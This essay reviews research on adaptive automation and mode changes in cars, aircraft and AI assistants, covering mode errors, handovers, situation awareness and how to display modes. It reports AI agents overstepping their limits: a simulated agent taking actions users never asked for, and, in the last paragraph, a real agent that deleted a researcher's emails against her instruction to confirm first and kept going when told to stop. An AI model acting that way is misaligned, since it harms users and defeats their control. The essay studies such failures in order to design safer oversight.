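*Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022) is a more recent comparison, in which 24 people used a driving simulator with two steering settings. The more sensitive setting turned the car's wheels twice as far for the same movement of the steering wheel, which helped in curves but made it harder to drive steadily on a straight road. In one version the setting changed automatically, and in another drivers changed it with a button when an arrow on the dashboard advised them to.

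On curved roads, drivers kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car changed the setting. Some of the drivers who used a button to change it spent part of the time in the wrong setting, and one drove all the curves that way. But the researchers had programmed the car with the right places to switch, an advantage that a real adaptive system would lack. The change was also milder than most changes of mode, since the driver steered throughout.

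Drivers disagreed about which version they wanted. Twelve ranked automatic changes first out of four systems, but ten ranked them third or fourth, below a steering setting that never changed. Only four ranked changing the setting with a button that low. When asked directly, 13 preferred to make the changes themselves and 11 preferred the car to do it. Many people might therefore turn off a system even if it improved average results.

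A compromise between automatic and manual switching may be more popular than either. In *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026), 25 people reviewed three designs for a study assistant that adapts to a learner's emotions. For real study tasks, 44% preferred the design that suggested changes and left the user in control, 32% the one that adapted by itself, and 24% the one that relied on the user to make changes. The participants were judging prototypes, so their preferences don't show which design would have helped them learn.

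*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies and found similarly mixed results. In one, performance was significantly better when the system made the changes. In another, user control was associated with lower workload, better situation awareness and more trust. In a third, neither system control nor user control could maximise performance while preserving situation awareness. The two may suit different jobs, since the studies differed in their tasks, triggers and measures of workload.

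### Comparisons with language models

There is much less direct evidence for AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of deciding what an agent may do. In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participant had asked for.

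One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model reviewed each action. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked the least of the agent's overreach, 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review. Based on Yan's counts, rule-writers blocked about 40% of it, which implies roughly 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with automatic review.

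The rules settled few decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. Most excessive actions therefore still came to them for approval during the day. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced permission requests from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

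Yan's result is a reason for caution about using standing rules to let people choose a mode, since most participants had in effect chosen manual approval again. It doesn't show whether people or systems should make the choice, because the three designs differed in several ways at once and none of them adjusted how often it asked to how busy the person was.

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing when a system should offer help. In its experiment, 30 people wrote with four versions of an assistant, all using the same model.

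| How the assistant helped | Editing time | Suggestions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only when the writer asked | 46 minutes | |
| Offered suggestions from the nearby text | 33 minutes | 19% |
| Also used the writer's earlier responses | 31 minutes | 22% |
| Also decided when and how to make suggestions | 31 minutes | 28% |

Almost all the time saved came from offering suggestions without waiting for a request. Letting the assistant decide when to offer them led writers to accept more of them but saved no further time. The versions also had different interfaces, and the first required writers to switch between windows about twice as often. Fang and colleagues did not report whether the finished texts were any better.

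Good timing may still matter for accuracy. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), people answered 62% of questions correctly when a language model's help matched their estimated state, 55% when the help was random, and 51% when it was deliberately mismatched. Performance varied widely between people, and none of the versions compared let them control the help. But if the pattern holds, an adaptive system that consistently misreads people could do worse than one that ignores their state.

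In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), when the AI offered help without being asked, programmers spent less time interpreting its responses and felt more productive, but they also felt more disrupted. Both can happen because a suggestion that fits the current line of code is quick to understand but can still break the programmer's concentration.

### Losing track of the mode

Suppose an autopilot has one dial for descending, which sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. A pilot turns it to 3.3, meaning 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot is in the other mode, so the aircraft starts to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. At 145 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees would be only about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft is losing height almost four times as fast as the pilot intended.

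This is a mode error, an action that suits one mode but not the one the system is in. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite research that implicates such errors in aviation accidents and in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. They say mode errors are more likely when a system has many modes and when it can switch between them automatically in response to changes in its surroundings. An adaptive system often has both features.

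An AI assistant that understands ordinary language can cause the same problem without a dial. When the traveller writes "the 7.40 looks good", she may mean only that she is interested in a flight the assistant has proposed. If the assistant has switched from proposing flights to booking them without asking her, she may have bought a ticket, even though her message was clear enough for the mode she thought she was in.

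### Losing track of the task

More automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it weakens situation awareness and makes it harder to recover when the automation fails, according to a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that Johnson summarises. Situation awareness here means knowing what is happening in the task, which a person can lack even when they know which mode the system is in. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* quotes Onnasch and colleagues' name for this pattern, the lumberjack effect ("the higher they are, the further they fall"). It also describes an experiment in which people performed better with a route the software proposed than with one they worked out themselves, but had significantly less situation awareness.

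A system usually returns work to a person when it meets a problem it can't deal with, which may be when the person most needs to know what has happened so far. If an assistant spends two hours comparing flights and then finds that snow is closing every route, the traveller gets back a harder problem than the one she handed over and has less time to solve it.

De Winter and colleagues note that automated driving can improve a driver's awareness if she has a reason to keep watching the road, because she no longer has to spend effort on steering. Johnson reports that people also notice critical changes more reliably if the system periodically gives them control than if it stays highly automated throughout. But each of those periods requires another handover.

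### Taking control again

A person needs time to resume a task, even after noticing that it is hers again. For driving, De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly people take over from automation. For AI agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover and how long she takes to be competently in control. It also recommends recording what information she received, whether the work was left intact, and what happened during the delay.

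The time between acknowledging a handover and being able to take control competently can decide the outcome. Suppose the traveller's meeting ends at 4:00, and the assistant then asks her to decide on a seat that the airline will hold until 4:05. She picks up her phone within seconds but takes eight minutes to find out what the assistant has searched, which options it ruled out and why this seat costs $400. By then, the seat is gone. A test that measured only how fast she responded would count this as a successful handover.

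Because of this delay, a brief change of mode may not be worthwhile. Suppose that handing her inbox to an assistant saves someone 20 seconds of work in every minute, but she needs two minutes to hand it over and four to catch up afterwards. The change saves time overall only if it lasts more than 18 minutes. An assistant that took over the inbox for ten minutes whenever she seemed busy would make her day longer, even if it was right every time that she was busy.

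The delay also makes it hard to measure the effect of a change. If a researcher measures only the ten minutes when the assistant is handling the inbox, the change appears to save more than three minutes. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* makes a similar point about automation that relieves people of immediate demands, because it can reduce their awareness and their readiness to recover control later. A fair comparison has to include the period after the person takes the work back.

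### Changes that come as a surprise

A change can do harm even when the new mode is better, because people plan around the mode they are in. In the steering experiment, the car changed to the sensitive setting 100 metres before the first curve, but when drivers were overtaking, it changed in the middle of heavy traffic. Automatic changes reduced drivers' effort on the curves but made no significant difference during overtaking. Melman and colleagues suggest that unpredictability may explain the overtaking result.

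People may also object to a change because they didn't ask for it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports Adam and colleagues' finding that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves, and may resist when the system starts it. Their resistance could be unreasonable if the system is right, but a person who keeps reversing a change loses its benefit and goes through the handover twice.

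Frequent mode changes make these problems worse. Johnson describes an experiment in which automation that changed mode too often, or for no clear reason, made people wonder whether it was malfunctioning. Saghafian and colleagues report that too many adjustments disrupt operators and harm their performance. The hand-and-brain chess players made weaker moves after switching roles, though the switches may not have been the cause.

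### Showing the mode and the reason

The obvious remedy for mode confusion is to display the current mode. Johnson recommends also displaying the reason for it, as in "Assisting because high workload detected". A useful message for the traveller would state what the assistant may do, for how long and why, such as "Until 4 p.m. I can spend up to $500 without asking, because your calendar shows a meeting." If the meeting has been cancelled, she can see that the assistant is relying on a false assumption, which a label such as "autonomous mode" would not reveal.

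The benefit of explanations is less certain. In earlier experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people used automated advice more accurately when a display showed more about how the software reached it. But in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the fuller display made no overall difference to accuracy. The researchers suggest that participants had already learned much of the information in a preliminary phase, or that mixing the two displays in one session disrupted them. The displays explained recommendations rather than changes of mode, so these results are only indirect evidence.

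People can also miss a mode display. The simulated car's dashboard was blue in one steering setting and red in the other, and an arrow showed drivers with the button when to change. About five of the 24 drivers still took a long time to change back after overtaking. Melman and colleagues consider hiding the setting to reduce distraction, but acknowledge that this might increase mode confusion. A text assistant can show the mode next to the decision it affects. A button that reads "Buy now for $400" is harder to misunderstand than one that reads "Continue" beneath a small mode label.

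### Warning people and changing less often

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a research review for the US Army, recommends that automation give ample warning before it returns control and signal clearly when and why it is doing so. The timing in the steering experiment might be a good example. At 100 km/h, the car took 3.6 seconds to cover the 100 metres before the first curve, and the steering setting changed gradually over 3.5 seconds, so drivers had the new steering just as they began to need it.

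The right amount of warning depends on how long the person needs to catch up. If the traveller needs eight minutes to understand her options and the airline's hold on a seat expires at 4:05, the assistant should send her a summary by 3:57 or try to extend the hold. A warning doesn't help if the person can't be reached or the change can't wait.

A designer can reduce surprises by making the system change modes less often. Johnson describes systems that require two signs of trouble, such as high workload and a drop in performance, before they step in. A designer can also set different thresholds for changing and for changing back. An assistant might take over messages when it is 90% sure that someone is busy, but return them only when it is less than 50% sure. If its estimate wavered between 85% and 95% all afternoon, it would change once instead of dozens of times. But it would sometimes keep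 the messages after the person was free.

### Making a change easy to reverse

Johnson also recommends letting people override a change quickly, for example by saying "I'll drive now". This limits the harm from a bad trigger and lets people who dislike automatic changes opt out while others keep the benefit. People can only override a change they notice, so the system still needs a clear display.

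Reversing a mode doesn't undo what the system did in it. If the traveller sets her assistant back to "ask first" at four o'clock, she still owns the non-refundable ticket it bought at three. When it works alone, an assistant can make its mode easier to reverse by choosing actions that are easy to undo. It could hold a seat instead of buying one, or buy a refundable fare if it costs only slightly more.

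The override also has to work when the agent misbehaves. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. She had asked for a cautious mode, but nothing outside the agent enforced it. A safer design would let her directly cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.
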